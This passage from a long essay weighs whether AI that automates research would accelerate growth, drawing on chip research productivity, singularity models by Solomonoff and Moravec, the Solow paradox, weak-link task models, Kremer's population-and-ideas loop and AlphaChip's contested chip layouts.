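| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 23 to 147 times |

Per doubling, chips have by far the weakest diminishing returns in the table, but their research productivity fell faster each year than the economy's because chips improved so quickly. Each doubling made the next only 15% harder, but over about 21 doublings in 43 years, that compounded to a factor of about 18 or 20. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept hiring researchers because so many industries wanted better chips. Chip sales paid for the research, as car sales did with the Model T.

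Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether researchers' productivity fell at all. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 is a far larger step than the first doubling, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people. A researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But percentages are the right unit for self-improvement, because the dispute is about whether the percentage growth rate would rise or fall once machines did the research.

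### What a 32-fold improvement would do

Take a chip that becomes 32 times better, which is five doublings, or ten years of Moore's law. Suppose first that researchers never duplicate one another's work and that their number stays fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{-\beta}$, where $A$ is performance, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it changes by a factor of

$$32^{-0.2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So the rate of progress halves, and the doubling time goes from two years to four. Companies avoided this by doubling their research staff about every ten years.

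Now suppose that chips do all the research on chips, so that research labour rises in proportion to their performance. The growth rate changes by a factor of

$$32^{1-0.2} = 16$$

The doubling time would fall from two years to six weeks. With the economy's $\beta$ of 3.1, the same 32-fold improvement would cut the growth rate to about 1/1,450 of its starting value even under full automation, and to about 1/46,000 with a fixed human staff. In both cases, growth would be much faster under full automation than with a fixed staff, but it would accelerate over time only in the first case.

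The 16-fold figure is probably too high, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. When Bloom and colleagues assumed that doubling the number of researchers raises their joint output by only about 68%, they estimated that research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. That implies a $\beta$ of about 0.15, in which case full automation would raise the growth rate about eightfold.

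The measured $\beta$ already reflects any help researchers got from better computers, because better tools show up in the data as higher research productivity. If computers had a weight of 0.1 in chip research all along, improvement was actually getting harder at a rate of about 0.28, and the 16-fold rise becomes 12-fold. If help from better computers had outweighed the rising difficulty, a fixed staff could have kept speeding up, and the measured $\beta$ would have been below zero. It was above zero, which suggests the loop was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

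Chips contributed to their own improvement, and the returns were good enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but this did not happen because the work was never fully automated. A chip with 32 times the performance does 32 times as many calculations, but companies still had to recruit and train engineers. The number of engineers grew 18-fold while transistor counts grew about three-million-fold.

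*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a similar estimate of the returns, an $r$ of about 5 for all inputs to chip research combined. If thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, and equipment and experiments the rest, $r$ for thinking alone is about 3. Forethought expects these returns to fall as transistors approach physical limits, since a transistor can't be smaller than a few atoms. The $\beta$ of 0.2 comes from data that end in 2014 and may be too optimistic for chips made now.

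### Two early forecasts

The idea that machines might take over chip research is older than these estimates. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, modelled it in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once machine researchers matched the human computer science community, there would be twice as much research, so the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more machine researchers. His equations are

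$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad \frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.173\,c$$

Here $c$ is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. $R$ is yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that one year of spending at $R = 1$ would buy as many machine researchers as there are human ones, at the starting price. The first equation describes how spending adds researchers, and the second describes how researchers make computing cheaper.

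For any positive level of spending $R$, $c$ reaches infinity in finite time. This takes 4.6 years if $R$ is 1, 11 years if $R$ is 0.1 and 21.5 years if $R$ is 0.01, so spending a hundred times less delays it by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff also estimated when this would happen. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. Falling prices would bring that down to about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought that a research community a hundred times larger was very likely by then. The dates also required somebody to invent a machine that could think as well as a scientist. He thought this depended on a general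 theory of problem solving, which might be one to 50 years away.

The roboticist Hans Moravec built a simpler model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). It assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in finite time. The same happens if people keep working alongside the computers, although progress looks normal at first. Moravec called the assumption that each piece of knowledge multiplies speed "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete.

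The programmer Hal Finney raised the same doubt in the mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec revised his equations to make the rate of improvement proportional to performance raised to some power. If the power is above 1, performance becomes infinite in a finite time, but that time is far in the future if the power is only slightly above 1.

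Both men assumed that a fixed number of people could keep computers improving at a steady percentage rate, which amounts to a $\beta$ of zero. The record of Moore's law rules this out. If growth had been proportional to research effort, the 18-fold rise in researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

The equation still predicts infinite performance after the mistake is corrected. With a $\beta$ of 0.2 and machines doing all the research, the power in Moravec's later equation is 1.8. Starting from Moore's law's usual pace, performance would become infinite in about three and a half years, less time than it takes to develop two generations of chips. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such equations leave out the time needed to go once round the feedback loop, which must shrink towards zero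 for growth to reach infinity. A new chip can't be used until engineers have designed it and made the masks, and the factory has processed the silicon, which alone takes months.

Forecasts of hardware were more accurate than forecasts of what it would do. Moravec predicted in 1988, as Finney recalled, that a $10 million supercomputer would have the computing power for human-level AI before 2010. By then, machines at that price did meet his estimate of the brain's power, but no software could make one do a researcher's work. Solomonoff predicted that a machine with the power of a brain would cost about $10,000 in 2025, which was also within a small factor of the truth on some common estimates of the brain's computing power. But machine labour had not taken over chip research by his starting date. As late as March 2025, Forethought wrote that humans designed and produced the chips used for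 AI.

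## What computers did to economic growth

A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to the economist Charles Jones. That is about 27 doublings in half a century. Over the same period, American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, so it doubled fewer than one and a half times. Conversable Economist (2026) points out that someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected most workers to be obsolete by now.

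Computer prices also fell faster than car prices ever did. In *The Progress of Computing*, William Nordhaus reports that early studies found quality-adjusted computer prices falling by 15% to 30% a year, and that later national accounts show falls of 25% to 45%. Car prices fell by about 11% a year at their fastest, and only for a decade or so.

### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. American output per hour of work grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while computers were spreading through offices and factories.

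The computer age then appeared in the productivity statistics for about ten years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) reports that US output per hour grew by an average of 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Growth slowed at about the same time in 28 of the 29 other countries with comparable data.

In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve, estimated how much information technology contributed to the surge in American productivity growth. They counted both businesses' use of computers, software and communications equipment and faster progress in making computers. Together these explained about two-thirds of a one-percentage-point rise in annual productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. The estimate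 assumes that computers earned their owners a normal return, but few economists doubt that information technology accounted for much of the increase.

Computers raised growth, but only modestly and briefly. After ten years of faster growth, output per hour in 2004 was about an eighth higher than it would have been at the old rate. Economists usually attribute the small effect to delay, faulty measurement or bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy.

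### Delay

The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in 1990 by comparing the computer with the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. Factories at the time ran on a central steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, most owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the old layout. They saved some money on power.

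The larger gains came when managers gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which made efficient assembly lines possible. Alternating current made electricity practical for factories, but in 1919, about 30 years after the industry began moving to it, at least half of American factories still had no electricity. The new layout took up to 30 years to become common. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the end of the transition to the 1940s and quotes David's description of it as "far from automatic".

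Computers followed a similar course. They reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit, so Solow made his remark just as they were becoming common. Brynjolfsson and a colleague found in 2003 that the productivity gains from a firm's computers kept growing for about seven years after the purchase. Companies that installed large planning systems typically spent several times as much on training and new procedures as on the hardware and software. Online shops attracted great excitement in the late 1990s, but they made only 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and took two decades to approach 10%.

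This kind of spending also distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and it takes ten of them off production to redesign how the firm works. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the new procedures they create. After the redesign, all 100 return to production and make 115 units a year. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement just as the earlier figure understated it. The dip and later rise form a J when plotted over time, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the pattern the productivity J-curve.

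*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) estimates that by the end of 2017, uncounted investments in computer hardware and software had left American productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure. Even if this whole gap had accumulated within 30 years, it would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth.

The lag between the adoption of computers and their effect on productivity explains the timing of the 1995 surge well, but not why the surge stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in the era of electricity and the internal combustion engine, productivity also grew slowly for about 25 years and then quickly from 1915 to 1924. After a second slow period, growth recovered to 2.7% a year between 1933 and 1940. They line up 1915 with 1995, which would put the computer's second surge in about 2013, but American productivity growth was still weak in 2016.

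Computers were still improving when the second slowdown began, so a stall in computing did not cause it. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s, about ten years after productivity slowed. They suspect that the problem was skills and organisation. Their view is consistent with a delay in the gains from computers, but fifty years after the first microprocessor, delay alone is no longer a sufficient explanation.

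### Mismeasurement

Official output includes only what people pay for, so a free map on a phone adds almost nothing to it, however much time the map saves. On this account, computers kept raising living standards after 2004, but the statistics did not measure the gains.

Uncounted digital goods would have to be worth a very large amount to explain the slowdown. If output per hour had kept growing at 2.8% a year after 2004, it would have been nearly a fifth higher by 2016. Chad Syverson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, put the lost output at $2.7 trillion a year or more. He compared this with published estimates of what free online services are worth to their users, and the largest was less than a third as much. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, the slowdown should also have been worse in countries where people used or made more information technology, but it was not.

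David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by correcting the price data for computers and related equipment. Their corrections made the slowdown after 2004 look slightly worse. They added more to growth in 1995–2004 than afterwards because the United States made more of its own hardware in the earlier period.

Statisticians also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, such as antibiotics and electric light. Mismeasurement can explain a change in growth only if the error has become larger, and the studies find little sign of that.

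### Weak links

Weak links, such as construction in Ramani and Wang's example, may also have limited how much computers helped the economy. Economists analyse weak links with a task model, in which production requires many tasks that either people or machines can do. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people.

The effect of better machines then depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Between 0 and 1, every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of calculation leaves output finite.

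Suppose that machines get $m$ times better at tasks that account for a share $s$ of all costs, and that nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of

$$\left(1 - s + s\,m^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}\right)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

If an insurance company spends half its budget on calculating premiums and half on dealing with customers, and σ is 0.2, doubling the productivity of calculation raises the company's output by 17%. Making calculation ten times as productive raises output by 19%, and making it infinitely productive raises output by the same amount, after rounding. Nearly all the gain comes from the first doubling, because from then on the company is short of people to deal with customers.

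Jones applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. If AI did all cognitive work, and that work made up half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist. This calculation is based on everyone whose work the machines take over staying idle. If those people moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be much bigger. The table compares the two assumptions for machines that are infinitely good at the tasks they take over, again with σ at 0.2.

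| Share of costs that machines take over | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.01 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 320 times |

The right-hand column is an upper limit, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. But in the long run people do change occupations. Most Americans once worked on farms, and their descendants took other jobs when tractors reduced the need for farm labor.

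Computers improved 100-million-fold without becoming a larger part of the economy. Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate that computers accounted for about 3.7% of American business income before the boom of the late 1990s, 4.3% at its height and 3.0% more recently. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, instead describes the share as roughly constant for decades, because demand for computation has grown almost exactly as fast as its price has fallen. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

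The share might have fallen much further if people had not kept finding new uses for computers. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) tries to measure how much such new uses matter, for computers and all other machines. It estimates that machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. During those years, productivity grew by 1.2% a year after allowing for growth in labour and capital. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Because machines and other capital earned 35% of income on average, this faster improvement added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points, to annual growth. All other sources of productivity growth together added roughly zero.

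They then estimate that productivity growth would have been 87% lower if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept doing the same third of the work, and the other two-thirds would have held output back. On this account, computers mattered a great deal to growth after 1950 because they took over tasks that would otherwise have become weak links. Machines had to keep taking over new tasks just to keep growth at its usual rate.

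The weakest part of the estimate is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti had no historical data on this, so they used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as in ChatGPT's estimates, their lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. The result also depends on σ. The lost growth is 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

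Jones and Tonetti also use their model to project growth, with machines taking over research tasks as well as production. In the figures Jones presented in May 2026, growth rises from 2.0% to about 3% over several decades if AI continues the past pattern of automation, and income per person in 2060 is 15% above its old trend. The results have changed as Jones and Tonetti have revised the paper; they put this income gain at 19% in January and 13% in March. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, and it eventually explodes unless some essential tasks always need a person.

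Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from the optimists' side, accepts the model but expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030. The value of σ, which a later version of the paper lowers to 0.2, would then matter much less, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply rather than human labour. Past automation can't settle whether that will happen, since no earlier machine could learn most jobs. Automation has been gradual so far, with machines taking over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

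### Looking for an economic singularity

Nordhaus tested directly whether computing was about to make growth explode, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which first circulated in 2015. He reasoned that this could happen only if information can readily replace other goods and inputs. Cheap computing would then spread through the economy until it dominated, and growth would keep accelerating. He looked for seven signs:

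- Consumers spend a growing share of their money on information goods.
- Productivity growth speeds up.
- Capital, which includes machines and software, earns a growing share of national income.
- The stock of capital grows faster than output.
- The price of capital goods falls faster and faster relative to other prices.
- Computers, software and similar assets make up a growing share of all capital.
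- Wage growth speeds up.

Only two of the seven tests supported a singularity. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of capital. Both were rising so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away.

The first of these trends has continued. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. But computers may not explain much of this rise, since their own share of income fell. The more telling failure is that productivity growth slowed when it should have sped up.

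These tests could show only whether an acceleration had already begun. Nordhaus's data end before language models existed, and a technology that suddenly became able to replace workers would not show up in data from earlier decades. Past productivity growth is also a poor guide to future growth. Nobody could have predicted the surge of 1995 from the figures for the 1980s, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared successive ten-year periods since 1948, they found that growth in output per hour in one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in the next.

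### The smartphone years

In a January 2023 essay, the economist Eli Dourado drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same record. Since about 2005, people have gained smartphones, fast internet connections and almost unlimited free entertainment, yet by his calculation American productivity has grown more slowly than at any other time in the past century. He expects AI to do similarly little for productivity growth.

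Dourado examines what holds back four large industries. In housing, it is mainly the rules on what people may build and where. In energy and transport, it is permits and regulation. In medicine, it is the cost of clinical trials, which rose from about $10,000 per patient to $500,000, mostly, he thinks, because of how the industry runs them. Computers removed none of these obstacles. AI may produce vast amounts of text and video, but the media industry is only about 2% of the world economy, so even a revolution there would have little effect on total output.

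This is a version of the weak-link argument that identifies the weak links, and it also shows why a very popular invention can do little for growth. Dourado recalls watching an online video in the late 1990s that played at one frame a second, and concluding that the technology would never work. He was wrong, but he thinks he would have been right to say that online video would add little to economic growth.

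The best reply is that smartphones did hardly anyone's job. They made it easier to find and send information, but they didn't add to the number of nurses, builders or scientists. Software that can do a worker's job acts more like an increase in population, because it adds labour to every industry that can use it, including the research that might find cheaper ways to generate power or test a drug. The smartphone years are therefore weak evidence of what machines that replace labour in general would do to growth.

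The reply works better for some of Dourado's obstacles than for others. A trial that needs many hours of skilled work per patient would get cheaper if machines did that work, but adding AI architects would not allow flats to be built where the law forbids them. Faster progress might push governments to change such laws, especially if other countries got rich by doing so, though two decades of cheap computing did little to change them.

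### Cheap calculation and cheap researchers

Electronics, like the car, barely changed the long-run trend in economic growth, despite the surge after 1995. Engineers also used chips to design better chips, so the history of electronics is better evidence about self-improvement than the history of the car. It shows that a technology can help to improve itself, get better at a rate no other industry has matched, and still leave growth below the 3% ceiling.

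The reason seems to be that computers made calculation almost free but left other inputs scarce. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that a computer does almost instantly once a person has decided which matrix to invert. People still had to make such decisions, so they continued to limit the pace of research.

The history of computers is therefore good reason to doubt that cheaper text, images or computer code will raise growth much on their own. If AI makes these things nearly free and changes little else, the result will be the same as it was with calculation. But computers never replaced the people who choose the questions and interpret the answers, so their history cannot show what would happen if a machine did. Such a machine would act directly on the weak link, though experiments could still slow research.

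## How population and ideas once sped up growth together

For most of history, better technology increased the number of people who could do research, something cars and computers never did. A better plough or a new crop fed more people, and some of them thought of further improvements. Many economists believe this feedback loop made growth speed up over thousands of years.

In figures from Forethought, each doubling of world population took less time than the one before. At a steady growth rate, every doubling would have taken the same time. The last column shows how long each doubling would have taken if the doubling time had halved whenever population doubled.

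| Year | World population | Years until it doubled | Years if the doubling time had halved each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 | 550 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 | 275 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 | 138 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 | 69 |

### Kremer's model

The economist Kremer (1993) gave the standard explanation of this pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use each idea at once. In the model, this makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population.

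Kremer took his other assumption from Thomas Malthus. When food was plentiful, more children survived, and population rose until income per person fell back to subsistence. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra person adds less food than the last. If land accounts for a third of production, which Kremer thought a generous figure, eight times as many people produce only four times as much food. If technology also becomes twice as good, they produce eight times as much, just enough to feed everyone as before. At that share, population grows three times as fast as technology.

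Together the two assumptions give

$$\frac{\dot{P}}{P} = 3gP$$

where $P$ is population and $g$ is how productive each person is as an inventor. A population twice as large grows twice as fast, so its doubling time halves. This is self-sustaining acceleration, because nothing outside the loop has to grow.

Taken literally, the equation gives an infinite population on a particular date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the population record and announced that the date was Friday 13 November 2026. The day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

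Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until year 1, and 0.073% from year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was about 2%. Across 37 periods, growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. On his figures, the population doublings since year 1 took roughly 1,150, 580, 145, 75 and 37 years. The doubling time roughly halved at each step, as the model predicts, except around the Industrial Revolution, when it fell by three quarters.

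### Regions cut off by rising seas

Many things besides population increased over those centuries, so a long record can't show that population was the cause. Kremer therefore compared regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and their technology should have advanced faster.

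By 1500, the societies that had started with more people had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians, who ranked fourth, lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to starting population, the chance of the four surviving societies ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

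Kremer also set the model to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculated what it implied for the others.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well, but its figure for the Americas is more than six times too low. The test also covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suited to farming than Australia, which alone could explain why Australians did not take up farming. The test supports Kremer's loop, but it can't separate the effect of population from the effect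 of geography.

### Why the loop broke

A human population can grow only so fast. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income per person starts to rise. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children. Economists give several reasons, including that raising children takes time, which becomes more valuable as wages rise, and that parents spend more on educating each child.

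Davidson dates this fall in birth rates to about 1880 in the richer countries. After that, higher output there made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their numbers. World population kept growing quickly for several more decades because birth rates fell later elsewhere.

The equation for research shows what this did to growth. Technology improves at a rate of $L/A^{\beta}$, so the rate stays steady only if research labour $L$ grows as fast as $A^{\beta}$. This means that

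$$\text{growth of technology} = \frac{\text{growth of research labour}}{\beta}$$

For the whole economy, where $\beta$ is about 3.1, productivity growth of 1.5% a year requires research effort to grow by nearly 5% a year, doubling every 15 years. Population never grew that fast, so countries sustained that growth by moving a larger share of workers into research, which can't go on forever. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, productivity growth would eventually fall to about 0.3%.

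On this account, income has grown at a steady 2% a year since about 1900 because the rising number of researchers roughly offset the rising difficulty of the problems they worked on. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that rising population ultimately explains that growth. He expects income growth to slow this century if nothing else changes, because the United Nations projects much slower population growth.

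### Buying researchers

Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines have always been accumulable, and people were until birth rates fell. Davidson argues that AI able to do the work of researchers and other workers would make labour accumulable again. Higher output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They find that most standard growth models predict explosive growth under this condition, which they define as growth of at least 30% a year.

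Wealth slowed the old loop between population and ideas because richer parents chose to have fewer children. It would not slow the AI loop in the same way, because a richer company will buy more computers as long as they earn back their cost. The AI loop could also run faster, since raising and training a person takes about 20 years, while copying a program onto existing hardware takes very little time.

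Cars and computer chips did not restore the link between output and research labour, because no number of them could replace a researcher. The theory therefore predicts steady growth throughout the age of cars and electronics, so the record from that period does not count against it. The record also does not confirm the theory's prediction for AI, because no earlier machine could replace a researcher.

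The old loop was also not recursive self-improvement, even in the weak sense of a technology contributing something to its own improvement. Ploughs fed the people who designed new tools, but did not help with the design. The loop is a precedent for a growing supply of labour across the whole economy.

### Doubts about the ancient figures

All of this assumes that growth sped up before modern times, and the evidence for that is poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer had argued that errors would work against his result, because an estimate that is too low makes later growth look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. That is a good argument if the errors are random, but not if thousands of years of data are based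 on one person's guess.

Garfinkel also repeated the test using only data up to 1700. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate rises in proportion to population, an exponent of 1. Garfinkel's estimate was between −0.2 and 0.5, where zero means exponential growth at a constant rate. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as a long smooth curve.

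The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in a reply to Garfinkel. He argued that if population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, the same rate would have produced a 13,000-fold rise in the 10,000 years before year 0. Kremer's figures show a rise of only about 40-fold, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But Christiano conceded that the comparison depends heavily on the figure for year 0. If population only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise, and errors in the data could explain the gap between that and 40-fold.

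David Roodman, who built a statistical version of Kremer's model in 2020, replied that the exponent need not be 1, since growth accelerates with any exponent above zero. He estimated it at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Yet when he fitted his model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was near the top of the model's predicted range. He accepts that growth may have sped up in bursts.

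Kremer's loop does not accelerate if diminishing returns are strong enough. With land at a third of production, it accelerates only if $\beta$ is below 3. One of Kremer's calculations implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6, because he compared the growth of technology with population growth of 1% a year. The later estimate of 3.1 compares technology growth with the growth of research effort, which was about five times as fast. At 3.1 the acceleration disappears, although a smaller share for land would bring it back. An estimate from modern laboratories may not apply to ancient farmers, but the result depends on which estimate one uses. Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion.

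### Separate eras, coal and institutions

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced the single accelerating curve with three eras, each with its own steady growth rate. World output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. In the industrial era, the model's doubling time approaches 6.3 years. The actual figure was about 15 years when he wrote, a gap he attributed to a transition still under way. The model's average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best single accelerating curve, but a model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so the smaller error is weaker evidence for separate eras than it looks.

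Hanson suggested that each new way of growing became possible only when the economy reached a certain size, density or level of technology. With each new era, the economy's doubling time became 140 to 250 times shorter, and another jump of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Two past jumps are far too few to support such a forecast, but they show that a long period of steady growth can end, so growth may not stay at 2%.

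Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution give population a smaller role. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while English coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that burned coal and saved labour. Yakovenko finds that the yearly increase in world population roughly quadrupled around 1700, and he credits industry and fossil fuels. That explanation fits the timing poorly, since Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century. Maize and potatoes from the Americas may account for much of the increase before then.

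Economists such as Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu see institutions, including secure property rights and limits on rulers, as the main cause of growth. Some modern countries have stagnated under bad governments and then grown quickly after reforms, with little change in population. Kremer answers that institutions determine how well a country uses ideas, while the number of ideas depends on how many people are in contact with one another. Belgium, he wrote, is richer than Zaire even though it did not invent most of the technology it uses. But if growth took off because of institutions or cheap energy, more inventors would not have been enough by themselves, and more artificial researchers might not be enough either.

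### Without the long-run data

Without the ancient figures, there is no evidence that such a loop ever ran for thousands of years. Forecasts made by extending the curve also lose their basis, including the median date of 2043 that Roodman's model gives for the first year of 30% growth. The argument about AI then depends on economic theory, with no historical record to support it.

The theory has support from modern data. Birth rates fell as incomes rose, research effort grew many times while the growth rate stayed level, and any number of people can still use the same idea at once. Erdil and Besiroglu find the case for AI persuasive even if this account of economic history is wrong, though they give some weight to theories based on institutions.

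Whether growth accelerates also depends on what work the AI systems do. With $\beta$ at 3.1, progress would slow down if machines did all the research and nothing else. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates at the same value because the machines also do the rest of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for more machines.

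## AI systems that improve single parts of AI

Several AI systems have improved a part of the technology they depend on, such as a chip's layout or the code that trains a model. Each worked on one well-defined problem with a measurable result, which makes it possible to tell how large the gains were and whether they helped produce further gains.

### AlphaChip

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Each has dozens of blocks, and designing a block includes deciding where to put large components such as memory arrays. AlphaChip, which Google introduced in 2020, places these components on a grid one at a time. It learns by trial and error to raise a score based on wire length and how crowded the layout is. Before laying out a new chip, it trains on blocks from earlier TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

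Google compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of its own engineers. According to The Decoder, AlphaChip's wires were 3.2% shorter in 10 blocks of the TPU v5e and 6.2% shorter in 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip. People chose the criteria for scoring layouts, and the TPU team decided which layouts to use.

Other researchers dispute AlphaChip's advantage. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that human experts and an older method, simulated annealing, mostly did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every one that improves the score. It also keeps some that worsen the score, but fewer over time, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had skipped the practice stage, used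 far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested designs meant for much older factories. The journal *Nature*, which had published Google's results, investigated and upheld them in 2024.

Cheng and colleagues then revised their paper to answer the complaints. They started from a trained version of AlphaChip that Google had released, doubled the recommended number of training rounds and added designs for a more modern manufacturing process. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine comparisons, while AlphaChip did better on signal timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six tests on the larger designs. AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on one of those designs, and simulated annealing used about 900.

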